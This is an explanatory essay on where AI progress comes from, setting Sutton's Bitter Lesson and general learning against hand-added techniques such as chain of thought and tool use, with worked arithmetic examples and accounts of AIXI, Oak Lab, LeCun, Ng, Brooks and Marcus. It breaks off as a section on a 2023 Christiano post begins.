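# General learning mechanisms or added techniques: where progress in AI comes from

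## What the dispute is about

Most recent progress in artificial intelligence has come from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers (their weights, or parameters) that a training procedure sets from data. Researchers largely agree on that. They disagree about what makes each generation of these systems better than the last, and so about where to put money and effort next. Four answers are in circulation:

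- Progress comes from one general learning method given more and more computation, a position best known from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.
- Progress comes from techniques that engineers add to a model one at a time, such as having it write out its reasoning or look things up with a search engine.
- These techniques are less of a jumble than they look, because a general theory explains why they work and a model can learn them for itself.
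- Scale, combined with rewards that a program can check automatically, is enough to take AI past human ability.

People's views do not fit neatly into these four positions. An article in the newsletter Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling up language models will not by itself produce human-level AI. Rather than added techniques, he proposes a different general learning method, in which a network predicts compressed summaries of what it observes, whereas today's models predict individual words or pixels. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects a return to an "age of research", this time "with big computers", which is compatible with nearly every position on the list.

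### How a current system is built

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Current models use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. To produce one token, a transformer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, then further arithmetic transforms the result. The top layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again to produce the next one.

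A model's designers fix its number of layers in advance, so the model uses as many layers to produce the last word of a proverb as a digit in the middle of a long product. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, describes this as a depth of O(1), meaning that it stays constant as the problem grows, and treats each extra token the model writes as one more step of computation.

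The weights get their first useful values in pretraining. The model goes through a very large body of text and at each position assigns probabilities to the next token. Training adjusts the weights to push down

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

a quantity that is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that in fact came next. The result is a base model. It continues text plausibly, and doing that well takes a good deal of information about the world, but it has had no training yet in getting things right.

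Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies some of that. The model attempts a task, a reward scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned reward more likely. The method is older than language models, and SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, points out that it was behind the systems that mastered Go and chess. With language models it has worked best where the reward is verifiable, meaning that it is set by an automatic check, such as whether the answer matches a known one, the code passes its tests, or a proof checker accepts the proof. The program or model that does the checking is the verifier. Attempts vary because the program samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. If every attempt at a problem fails, this kind of training has nothing to reinforce. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers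 is correct.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training. In continual learning, a model would keep learning during use, with no separate training phase. The sceptics in Transformer's article want this, among other things, and do not think current methods can provide it.

A finished product contains more than a network. The model may write intermediate reasoning before its answer (a chain of thought). It may also call outside programs, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, and read what they return (tool use). The model runs inside a harness, which *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) defines as the prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic that support the model's interaction with its surroundings. Some of this uses inference compute, the computation needed to run a model rather than train it.

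An added technique is a method that people devise and attach to a model to improve it. Critics call such techniques "hacks". Researchers compare a technique with plain scaling by estimating its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to get the same improvement without it.

### One multiplication, four ways

Take 4,738 × 6,291, which comes to 29,806,758, and suppose that a model has to give the answer at once, with no working.

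The difficulty is in the carries. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. Column k of the product collects the sum sₖ of all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry rₖ₋₁ from the column before. The digit to write down is the remainder of that total after division by 10, and the rest carries over:

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10, rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋.

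In the thousands column (k = 3), the products are 4×1, 7×9, 3×2 and 8×6, which add up to 121. Adding the carry of 5 from the hundreds column gives 126, so the digit is 6 and 12 carries over. The carry of 5 depends on six other products, so this one digit depends on ten of the sixteen digit products. The model has to produce it in one pass through its layers.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer on four-digit multiplication problems, each written as a question followed directly by its answer. They reversed the digits so that the carries run in the order of writing. The model got under 1% of the products right. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest, then the third lowest, but never the four in between. A twelve-layer network did no better. Bai and colleagues remark that scaling does not help,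 but this needs some caution, because twelve layers is still tiny and they cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95%. People designed the network, the training procedure, the digit order and the supply of problems, but left how to multiply entirely to learning.

Now let the model write out its working:

- 4,738 × 1 = 4,738
- 4,738 × 90 = 426,420, running total 431,158
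- 4,738 × 200 = 947,600, running total 1,378,758
- 4,738 × 6,000 = 28,428,000, running total 29,806,758

Each line is a much smaller task than the whole, and the model can read it back after writing it. If the model learned this layout from worked examples, people designed the procedure and the model learned to carry it out.

Bai and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on examples with the working included, then deleted a few tokens of the working from the left at each round of training, until only the question and the answer remained. People chose both the steps in the working and the schedule for removing them. The final model answers at once and gets 100% of the four-digit products right. Two layers are therefore enough for the task, and the earlier model failed because training didn't find the solution. The network now does the working in its internal numbers, an example of latent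 reasoning, which is intermediate computation that never appears as text.

A calculator changes what the model has to do. The model writes a short call in an agreed format, naming the multiplication tool and the two factors. The harness detects the format, stops the model, runs the program, and pastes 29806758 into the text, and the model continues from there. People designed the calculator, the format, the loop that connects them, and probably an instruction mentioning that the tool exists. The model had to learn when to make a call, how to copy eight digits without error, and what to do with the result. It did not have to learn any of the arithmetic, which the program does very reliably. Wei, whose paper is about getting networks to multiply, uses Python's built-in integers to get the correct answers.

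In the last version, the model has the calculator and room to write, and is trained by RL on a large set of arithmetic problems with a reward only for a correct final answer. On 4,738 × 6,291 it might make sixteen attempts. A few answer immediately, some work through the partial products, and a couple call the calculator. Most of the calculator calls and some of the longhand attempts earn the reward, and training makes both methods more likely on similar problems. If the developers also subtract a little reward for every token, training favors answering 7 × 8 directly and keeping the calculator for larger problems. The model learns which method to use as well as the details of each, but people still supply the available methods, the problems, the verifier and any length penalty.

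Something like this happens with written steps. In a year-end review excerpted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that models trained on automatically verifiable rewards "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", including breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. "Spontaneously" is a little strong, because the models' pretraining text includes many worked solutions written by people, but no one has to grade the individual steps.

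### Three things that "elegant" can mean

People on several sides of this argument praise their favoured approach as elegant and call the alternative a pile of hacks. "Elegant" can refer to at least three properties. A method can be mathematically simple, with a short, exact description. It can be general, so that it works unchanged on many different tasks. It can also be learned end to end, meaning that the error or reward on the final result adjusts every part of the system, with no hand-written stage in between. A method with one of these properties may lack the others.

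Wei's multiplier is a good counterexample. He lays out two binary numbers as a grid, where each cell holds the product of one digit from each number, and trains a network of only 321 parameters to update every cell from its immediate neighbours. Repeating the update moves the products into the right column and resolves the carries. The network trained on numbers of two to six bits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits (50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths). It is very simple, but it can only multiply. It was also not learned end to end. Wei designed the grid, filled in all the digit products before the network started, gave the network an extra input that marks odd and even, and trained it on the correct result of each single step. Other designs he tried on the same grid, including transformers, learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat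 it on larger grids. His result is strong evidence for choosing the right representation by hand, and it would be odd to cite it as evidence for general learning.

Training a transformer directly on questions and answers is nearly the reverse. The procedure is simple, it applies to any task with inputs and outputs, and it adjusts every weight based on the error in the answer. For four-digit multiplication, it produced the model that scored under 1%. One of the fixes Bai and colleagues found was to add a second training target, which requires the network to also predict the column total with its carry (the 126 above). They report that this is enough for the network to learn the task perfectly without ever seeing written steps, but the added target is a hint about multiplication that doesn't help with other tasks.

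"Simple" is also ambiguous, because a simple training rule can produce a complicated mechanism. When Bai and colleagues analyzed their successful network, they found that the first layer computes products of digit pairs and stores them at scattered positions in the text, and the second layer retrieves the products each column needs. The ten digits are represented internally as the corners of a pentagonal prism. This mechanism is not a short description of multiplication, even if one finds it beautiful.

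A part of an AI system can be general without being learned. Rodionov divides the parts of a harness, all written by hand, into those that work in any environment, such as access to a command line and a file system, and those built for one family of tasks, such as a controller for a particular kind of game.

Another example is a chain of thought trained only on whether the final answer is correct. The model learns the steps from the outcome, and they may include methods that no one thought to teach. But people decided that the model should write before answering, and that it should write ordinary text and read it back. This counts as a success for general learning if one looks at the steps, and as an added technique if one looks at the format. Both descriptions are accurate, and a fair amount of the dispute comes from giving only one of them.

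### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers had a version of this argument in the 1970s and 1980s, between "neats", who wanted orderly systems built on formal principles, and "scruffies", who put together whatever worked. Robert Abelson, a Yale psychologist on the scruffy side, used the labels in print in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* (1981). He credited them to an unnamed colleague, generally taken to be Roger Schank, and mocked the belief among formal linguists that "what is elegant must perforce be true and general". In a Usenet thread by Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996), *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*, the philosopher Aaron Sloman remembered Stanford as the home of logic and general-purpose methods, and MIT as the place where people thought such methods could not work without a lot of knowledge specific to each domain. Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*,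 argues that researchers used the labels partly to claim legitimacy for their own style of design. The labels also combined two questions that the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, separates in its entry *neats vs. scruffies*: whether a program should reason the way people say they do, and whether logic is the right tool. The old camps do not match the present ones well, because the neats' general method was logic that people wrote by hand, and today's is learning. Sloman had already noticed that neural networks did not fit the division, since their design uses neat mathematics but their behaviour on any problem of interest is scruffy. He guessed that a neat theory would one day explain why working intelligent systems have to be scruffy, because they act under time pressure on partial information, store conclusions for later use, and cannot practically trace every error that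 follows from a wrong conclusion.

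## The case for one general learning method

Rich Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, but he is at least as well known for a short essay on the history of his field. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, claimed that over seventy years of AI research the most effective methods were general ones that could put more computation to use, and that they won by a large margin. He rested the claim on four observations:

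- Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
- This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
- In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold up further progress.
- The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

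### Four cases and a cause

In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching very deeply on special hardware. Sutton recalls that researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess were unhappy, calling it brute force and objecting that people don't play that way. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with a value function, which estimates from a position how the game will turn out and which they learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models that did much more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later used even more computation and relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features such as edges with neural networks that have only a few built-in assumptions, mainly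 convolution, in which the network applies the same small filter across the image.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers work as if they will always have the same amount. In a 2026 interview he assumed a doubling every 18 months, which gives ten times as much computation after five years and a hundred times as much after ten. At that rate, a trick that helps as much as tripling the computation puts its inventor a little under two and a half years ahead, which is enough for a publication. But if the trick also makes the system worse at using extra computation, it becomes a handicap soon afterwards. Sutton says built-in knowledge and general methods needn't conflict in principle, but that in practice they compete for researchers' time, people get attached to one or the other, and human knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder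 to scale.

He therefore advises against building in our own ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetry. Because the world is endlessly complex, he thinks designers should supply only "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity.

As history, this is persuasive but selective. Sutton picked four fields where general methods won, and he does not count the general methods that had plenty of computation and still failed. Convolution also builds in human knowledge about images, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out within a week. The speech recognisers learned largely from recordings that people had transcribed, and the vision networks from photographs that people had labelled, so in half of Sutton's cases human knowledge kept coming in through the data. In 2019 he objected to knowledge that people write into the program, but not to knowledge in the training set. He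 now objects to both, which is largely why he criticises language models.

### The mathematical ideal

Could a method that assumes nothing about its subject work at all? On paper it can, given unlimited computation. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, worked out how to do prediction this way in the 1960s. Suppose you have seen a string of bits x and want to predict the next one. Take every program that a general-purpose computer U can run, keep those whose output begins with x, and weight each by 2 to the minus its length:

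M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p for which U(p) begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the number of bits of the program p that U has read by the time it has printed x. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose x is 01 repeated fifty times, a 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and the shortest program that prints fifty 01s and then switches to ones takes 35 bits. Both programs fit the data, but the first gets 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight, so Solomonoff's method gives a high probability to 0 as the next bit. This is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Solomonoff also proved that the method learns quickly. If a computable process μ generates the data, the expected sum of the squared differences between the method's probabilities and the true ones is at most (ln 2 / 2)·K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for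 μ. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that sum is less than 350, no matter how long the sequence runs.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this from prediction to action and called the resulting agent AIXI. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It chooses its action at step t by

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

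where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols mean the following:

- a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and the subscript gives the step. Steps before t have already happened.
- m is the last step the agent cares about, so rₜ + … + rₘ is all the reward still to come.
- q is a candidate program for the whole environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints the observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
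- "max" means that the agent assumes it will pick the best action whenever it has a choice, and Σ over o and r adds up all the ways the environment might respond.
- "arg max" selects the action that leads to the highest total.

In the AIXI equation, the sum over programs is Solomonoff's weighting, which is the learning part, and the alternating maxima and sums are a search through every possible future. AIXI therefore consists entirely of learning and search, the two methods Sutton recommends.

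Nobody can run either method. To calculate M(x), one would have to know which programs eventually print x. A program that has run for a year without printing anything may be about to do so or may be stuck in a loop, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine which in every case. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that rise toward M(x), but one can never know how far short they fall. AIXI has the same problem and also has to search a tree of possible futures. With ten actions and ten possible responses at each step, looking twenty steps ahead means considering 10⁴⁰ futures. Hutter described a computable version that considers only programs up to length l and running time t, but each decision takes on the order of t·2^l steps, which is infeasible even when l is only a few hundred bits.

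AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward, calculated with AIXI's own weights. This shows that goal-directed intelligence has a short, exact and completely general definition that contains no facts about chess or language. But the weights depend on the choice of U, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Enough data corrects a bad choice in pure prediction, but it may not for an agent, because the agent collects its own data. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter constructed weights under which AIXI expects zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed, possibly terrible, way of behaving. AIXI therefore never tries anything else, and never collects the data that could correct this expectation.

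The proof also doesn't cover agents with limited computation. Built-in knowledge is valuable to them because it saves computation, and Sutton tried to answer from history whether it is worth having in the long run. AIXI can't settle that question, and it doesn't show that a large neural network is a good approximation to the ideal.

Sutton's own premise hardly suits AIXI. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he and Javed, his former student, explain their big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent in such a world can never have the true program among its candidates, so it has to use rough approximations suited to the part of the world it is in and keep revising them as it moves.

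### Why language models only half fit

Many people who scale up language models cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support, but Sutton only partly agrees with them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel's *Richard Sutton*), he accepted that language models are a way to use massive computation, "up to the limits of the Internet", but said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge losing to a more general one.

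A second complaint is about computation after training. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel tries to restate Sutton's position. He points out that most of the computation used on a language model goes to running it for users, and that the model learns nothing while this happens. If the lesson is to find methods that turn computation into ability, much of this computation is wasted.

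Developers could try to get around the limits of human text by generating synthetic data. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "a big mistake", because a small program produces a small world that will be wrong about the real one. Javed objected that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat, someone would first need to understand echolocating flight well enough to generate the examples. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and that it works well. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build and repair the simulators. He doesn't object to simulation itself, but wants the agent to learn the simulator from its own experience so that it can also correct it. This argument is about cost and breadth, so synthetic data could still work very well wherever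 someone is willing to pay the engineers.

### Sutton and Patel on imitation

Sutton's deeper objection is that a model trained to continue human text has no goals, and he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that next-token prediction is a goal. Sutton answered that it can't count as one, because a correct prediction doesn't affect which tokens arrive. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against. Patel also pointed out that a model will predict a user's likely reply if you ask it to. Sutton said this wasn't a prediction in the sense he meant, because the model won't change if the user replies differently.

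Patel then asked why human text can't be the starting point, since a model that imitates people will sometimes get an answer right and can learn from there by trial and error. In the earlier multiplication example, a program that guesses the eight digits of 4,738 × 6,291 at random is right once in a hundred million tries, so it would almost never be rewarded. If a pretrained model gets it right one time in twenty, a batch of sixteen attempts has a 56% chance of containing at least one correct answer, which training can reinforce.

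Sutton did not dispute that this is possible. "There's never any reason why that has to be bad," he said, but he argued that in practice it always has been. His explanation, which he said was speculative, was that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach and then "get their lunch eaten" by methods that truly scale. His objection now concerns the psychology of researchers more than the capacities of networks, so a laboratory that knows about this tendency might avoid it.

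Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants wave their arms and move their eyes with no examples to copy, that squirrels don't go to school, and that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to human intelligence. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called this copying a small thing on top of trial and error.

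In his written reply about a week later, Patel borrowed Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, he argued, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He also noted that AlphaGo, which started from human games, was already superhuman, though AlphaZero later did better without them. With this example, his best, Patel grants Sutton that learning from scratch may win in the end but denies that using human data prevents that progress.

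His suggestion that imitation is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token long is less convincing, because Sutton's objection was about how the two differ. Pretraining data supplies the correct token, while reinforcement learning only scores the model's own choice, and that choice affects what happens next.

Patel concedes that a model given a single reward for a correct final answer learns only about one bit from an episode that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Animals plainly learn much more than that from what they see and hear. He thinks continual learning is necessary, and that a fairly simple addition to current models might provide it, such as letting a model decide when to fine-tune itself on what it has seen.

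By 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed said that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model goes on learning afterwards. The remaining disagreement is technical. Patel would not be surprised if developers could add continual learning to existing models. Javed thinks they will have to train new models from scratch, because a network has to learn how to keep learning while it learns everything else.

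### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe what should come next in AI. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The paper divides recent history into three eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered board games and video games but never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. In the era of human data, AI gained breadth, but agents lost the ability to discover things for themselves. The era of experience is supposed to combine that breadth with the ability to discover.

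Silver and Sutton want to change AI agents in four ways. Agents should live in one long stream of experience, perhaps for years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They should act on the world directly, through computers, sensors and robot arms. They should plan and reason in whatever way works best, which is unlikely to be human language. And their rewards should come from the consequences of their actions. If an expert scores cake recipes only by reading them, an agent trained on those scores can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton call it a grounded reward when someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted.

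Rewards in the distant future are an old problem with an old solution, temporal difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from situation s and adjusts it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α, the step size, sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, captures a piece, and then estimates it at 0.70. With no immediate reward and γ = 1, the term in brackets is 0.20. That increase reinforces the capture long before the game ends, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.52. Sutton told Patel that the same mechanism could guide someone through the ten years it takes to build a company. That is a big step from backgammon,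 and he offered no experiment showing that the mechanism can work over such a long period.

Choosing the reward is also harder than it looks. Silver and Sutton list dozens of signals available in the world, from heart rate to exam results to carbon dioxide levels. They propose a neural network that combines these signals to suit the user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is unhappy. This still requires human judgement, but less of it.

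Their two main examples fit Patel's position rather well. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, started from about a hundred thousand proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million itself. DeepSeek's reasoning model learned its problem-solving strategies through reinforcement learning, but its base model was pretrained on human text. These examples are good evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human examples, but they don't show that it can do without them.

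Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026) reports that he thinks language models are powerful but limited by human knowledge, and that he wants AI that discovers things humans don't know.

### Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed announced their company, Oak Lab, in July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet*, the company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with present technology, because just storing that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He and Sutton are counting on computation getting cheaper over five to ten years, and on better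 algorithms.

Sutton now sounds more radical than he did a year earlier. In 2025 he and Silver wrote that current technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was already a powerful enough foundation. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* now quotes him calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas".

The most pressing defect is catastrophic forgetting: train a network on one new example and it may damage much of what it knew before. Sutton and Javed propose two remedies. The first is to give every weight its own step size, and to learn the step sizes too. In the simplest case, a linear predictor, weight i changes by

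wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the input to that weight, δ is the prediction error and αᵢ is the weight's own step size. IDBD, an algorithm Sutton published in 1992, raises αᵢ when successive errors keep pushing the weight in the same direction and lowers it when they push back and forth, which usually means that the weight is chasing noise. Weights that hold settled knowledge end up with tiny step sizes, so a new example barely moves them. Widely used training algorithms such as Adam also scale each weight's changes, but Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, criticise them for doing so by a rule of thumb. Oak Lab's first research post extends IDBD to neural networks. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the new version picked out the real pattern in the lab's own tests, where the standard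 method also absorbed the noise.

The second remedy is continual backprop. An ordinary network starts with varied random weights and gradually loses that variety during training. Continual backprop keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which of them are useful.

Both are parts of a larger design called Oak. The abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes how the agent is supposed to form its own abstractions. It constructs a feature of its situation, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns a behaviour that does so, learns a model of what that behaviour leads to, and plans with the model. A household robot might notice that being near its charger matters, learn to get there from any room, learn how long this takes, and then plan with "go to the charger" as a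 single step. The aim is for the same machinery to cover everything from muscle movements to air travel.

This approach is simple in that nobody writes in any facts about the world, as Sutton's lesson requires. But the learning machinery has many interacting parts, and Sutton calls it "rather meaty" in his abstract. He sees no contradiction, and told Sequoia Capital that his lesson never ruled out fancy algorithms, provided they scale with computation. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks this is why the big laboratories, with products to sell, won't take this route. He may be right, but his prediction also means that poor early results would not count against the idea, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether it is failing or just starting slowly.

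### Sutskever and LeCun

Sutskever and Yann LeCun both want a new principle, but their reasons differ from Sutton's and from each other's. Press coverage often groups together everyone who doubts that scaling is enough.

Sutskever, who now runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence, divides recent AI history into research from 2012 to 2020, scaling from 2020 to 2025, and research again from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). His main reason for expecting a return to research is that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours. He thinks current training does not provide what the second student has. He believes there is a principle behind it, but declined to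 say what he thinks that principle is.

Elegance is a matter of research taste, which helps researchers choose what to try. Sutskever said that he looks for beauty, simplicity and the right inspiration from the brain together, and that this gives him a belief strong enough to persist when an experiment contradicts it, since the cause may just be a bug. Many good researchers probably work this way, but their taste gives no one else a reason to expect success. Sutskever's approach is also in some tension with Sutton's warning against building our ideas about how we think into AI systems. However, Sutskever takes his inspiration from basic features of the brain, such as learning by changing the connections between neurons, and not from the contents of thought.

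LeCun objects to making models predict every detail of the world, because much of that detail is unpredictable and irrelevant. A network that has to predict every pixel of a video will use capacity on how the leaves move when it should be learning where the car is going. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes predicting in an abstract space instead. One network turns the present observation x into a summary s(x), another turns the later observation y into s(y), and a predictor estimates s(y) from s(x). Training reduces the distance between the estimate and s(y). The networks can easily bring that distance to zero by giving every observation the same uninformative summary, so the designers have to add something that forces the summaries to carry information.

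LeCun and Sutton both want an agent that learns a model of the world and plans with it, but they differ over reward. In a 2016 talk, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which learning by prediction is the bulk and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Sutton regards reinforcement learning as basic AI, although he told Patel that the agent should learn its world model from everything it senses, with reward as a small but crucial part. Their disagreement about architecture may be larger. LeCun's design has separate modules for perception, prediction, action and cost, with some basic drives wired in by hand. It would replace many of today's added techniques, but people would have to design its structure too.

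## The case for accumulating techniques

The argument for added techniques comes mostly from people describing how they improve models in practice, rather than from a famous essay like Sutton's. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who now runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave one such description in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter to the company's readers.

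Ng says that pretraining on the public web made models broad because the web covers so many subjects, and that progress got harder once laboratories had used nearly all of it. To teach a model a particular programming language or a narrow area of finance, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of text on the subject, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many "RL gyms", which are simulated environments for training it on a narrow set of tasks. Ng calls this work piecemeal and laborious. He still expects it to produce rapid progress, because the improvements add up and models generalise to a limited degree beyond what they were trained on.

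He doesn't claim this is a good way to learn. Like Sutskever, he thinks people generalise much further from much less practice. He allows that a breakthrough could make the work less piecemeal, but argues that nobody has to wait for one.

The letter is an experienced person's account and contains no measurements. Most of the work it describes goes into data and practice tasks, while the learning algorithm stays much the same from one gym to the next. Sutton's supporters could therefore say that the method is general and only the curriculum is made by hand. That is a fair description, but if the curriculum takes most of the effort and produces most of the improvement, an explanation of progress should include it.

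### Brooks on where the work went

In *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton, Rodney Brooks (2019) called it "sleight of hand" to say that learning systems succeed without human knowledge, because people have only moved their work elsewhere.

One of Brooks's examples is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, since stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network couldn't use this difference because the colour of a pixel depends on the lighting as well as the object, and it had not learned to separate the two even after training on tens of millions of images. Developers could assemble images that would train it to do so, but Brooks argued that they would then be building in the knowledge through their choice of images and labels, which is just as much human work as programming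 it directly. He said the same about choosing a network's architecture and training procedure, and concluded that researchers should compare everything each solution requires, including human ingenuity and electricity.

Sutton could reasonably reply that he cares whether human work keeps its value as computation grows, which depends little on how much ingenuity went into it. Engineers designed convolution once and have used it on every kind of image since, while a label describes a single photograph. A commenter under Brooks's post similarly proposed that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The results would be mixed for the work Ng describes. A well-cleaned collection of text will probably help the next, larger model too, but a gym that imitates one website may be useless after the site is redesigned.

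Brooks also thought that the supply of cheap computation was running out. He cited computer architects who saw the doubling time for a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models still grew by about 4.1 times a year. The doubling every 18 months that Sutton assumes would give growth of only 1.6 times a year. Developers must have got much of the rest by buying more chips and running them for longer. Brooks was therefore right to raise the expense of the approach, but wrong that slower improvement in chips would make it impractical.

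### Is a model with a code interpreter a hybrid?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he claims that the industry has adopted the idea without admitting it. Models such as OpenAI's o3 can call a code interpreter, which manipulates symbols by fixed, human-written rules, so Marcus counts the whole system as a hybrid.

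The usual reply is that the model learns to make the tool calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes two early examples. Toolformer's developers further trained a language model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. This took about 0.1% as much computation as pretraining. Training WebGPT to use a web browser took about 0.01% of the computation used in its pretraining.

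Marcus correctly identifies the parts, but his critics are right about how they come to work together. A more useful question is whether researchers should now build more symbolic machinery by hand. Scientific American quotes Sutton as saying that adding a symbolic element "is probably a mistake", and LeCun as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. But Sutton's objection doesn't apply well to a code interpreter, which contains no knowledge of chess or medicine and converts computation into answers very efficiently.

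Sutton's objection applies better to hybrids with rules for a single task, and Marcus partly agrees with him about those. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* praises a hybrid planning system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its neural competitor. But Marcus adds that the system was built for one purpose, that a neurosymbolic approach is only a starting point, and that he would prefer a general system that can work out what each situation needs. Sutton wants something similar but would build it differently.

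### A forecast from 2023

In July 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, that publishing what language models can and can't do reduces the risks from powerful AI. In the comments, he and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed about how such systems would improve.

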